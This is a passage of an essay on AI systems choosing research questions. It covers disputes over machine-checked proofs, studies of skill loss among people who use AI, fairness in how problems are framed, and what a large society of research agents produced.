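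Other mathematicians disputed the declaration itself. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand, he says, so machine proofs checked by software would add to their tools. People could then choose which results were worth understanding.

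This is persuasive for someone who needs a theorem to prove something else, but less so for someone who has to judge whether the theorem answers the intended question. With Erdős problem 124, for example, a mathematician had to recognize that Lean had checked a proof of an easier problem. Models may learn to explain their results well enough for people to make such judgments more often, but people would still have to spend time on the explanations.

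### Losing the practice

People who approve a model's objectives need to be able to recognize a bad one. Most researchers presumably learn to do this by posing their own questions and seeing some fail. The medallists similarly say that years of training develop the ability to formulate new questions as well as to produce answers. A doctoral student at Brown University told the South Korean news site iNews24 that when a model gives students a single ready answer, they lose the chance to look at a problem in several ways.

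Experiments on other skills suggest the worry is reasonable. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students who used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than students who had no chatbot, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints designed by teachers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm.

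In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among adults. They had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without. Participants who asked the assistant conceptual questions learned more than those who had it do the work.

Experienced people may lose skills as well. In a 2025 study of Polish clinics, Budzyń and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI. The share in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed.

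None of these studies asked anyone to formulate a research question. Feedback on a question takes much longer to arrive than feedback on an exam, so researchers already get little practice at formulation, and losing some of that practice could matter more. But people can learn to judge work they don't produce. Film critics, for example, rarely direct films. A researcher who compared ten draft questions a week from a model might see more good and bad questions than one who wrote two a year.

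Hao and colleagues found that research teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams, so fewer beginners may get any training. But junior scientists who used AI began leading projects about 1.4 years earlier than their peers, and leading a project usually means choosing its questions. They may have led projects earlier because ambitious scientists were quicker to adopt AI.

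A fairly simple experiment could test this worry directly. One group of doctoral students would write their own research questions and measures for a year, while another would choose among a model's drafts. Both groups would then look for planted flaws in a new set of objectives. If the second group did as well as the first, there would be much less reason for the worry.

Nguyen compares mathematical skill with the once-prized ability to determine longitude, which satellite navigation made unnecessary. The comparison works if nobody needs the old skill any more. But people who approve objectives would still need mathematical skill, because they can't check those objectives the way a navigator can check a satellite position against the coastline.

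### Whose interests count

Problem formulations often implicitly favour some people over others. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Samir Passi and Solon Barocas study how this happens, drawing on six months with a company's data science team. One project was for a business that gave car dealers "leads", the names of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. The business wanted better leads. The team had to decide what made a lead good and what it could predict from the available data, and it eventually used a person's credit score as a stand-in for lead quality.

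Each possible target would have raised different concerns. A model trained on dealers' past decisions might repeat their prejudices, while one based on credit scores would carry over any unfairness in the scores. Both would be designed to serve the dealer. A model that predicted which loans borrowers could comfortably repay would have served borrowers instead, even if its predictions were equally accurate. Testing the finished model for bias would not reveal that someone had chosen between these aims.

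Passi and Barocas found that the team they studied kept renegotiating its problem formulation and rarely discussed fairness explicitly while doing so. Automation would therefore not replace a careful ethical debate in most companies, but it could remove the meetings where someone might have objected and the people who could later explain why the team chose one target over another.

A model could also make the choice more visible. Gao and Xiao's agents listed alternatives to the decisions in published papers for less than $100 a paper. A company could require a similar list before each project, noting who would gain or lose under each option. The people affected would still need a way to object. The dispute in mathematics over OpenAI's release was partly about this, since the company had the computers and could choose the problems without the consent of those who worked on them.

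Park Han-woo, dean of social sciences at Yeungnam University, told iNews24 that researchers should set limits on authority and responsibility instead of banning AI. On this view, a model may propose an objective as long as a person can explain the choice, check it and answer for the result. This condition is hard to meet, because a person who has only read the model's justification may be able to repeat it without knowing what the model left out.

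### What would be gained

Agents could investigate many questions that people don't have time for, and even a modest answer to a neglected question can be useful. The 936 agents wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks, and a journal they founded handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each. People would still have to read the results or trust something else to choose among them.

Models could also leave much better records. Human researchers often abandon a failed idea without publishing it, so others try it again. In the 936-agent study, the researchers released the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and chat logs, and a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files that produced them. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. An archive like this lets a later researcher see which questions produced no useful results and check whether the idea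 or the experiment was at fault. It records only what the agents tried, so it doesn't include questions that none of them considered.

Agents don't need tenure, and people can change what they are rewarded for. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU in Munich, points out in the other response on Proofs and Prompts that universities and journals have long rewarded researchers for producing papers, and finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at it. In the society of agents, negative results received as many citations as positive ones once both earned the same credit. Twenty of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication, often within hours, which a human researcher with a reputation to protect might hesitate to do.

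Agents can follow fashion even without career pressure, as the crowding around early leaders showed. They can also pick up human fashions from the papers they learn from. But a laboratory could still assign some agents to unpopular questions for years without harming anyone's career, and it would be hard to ask a doctoral student to do the same.
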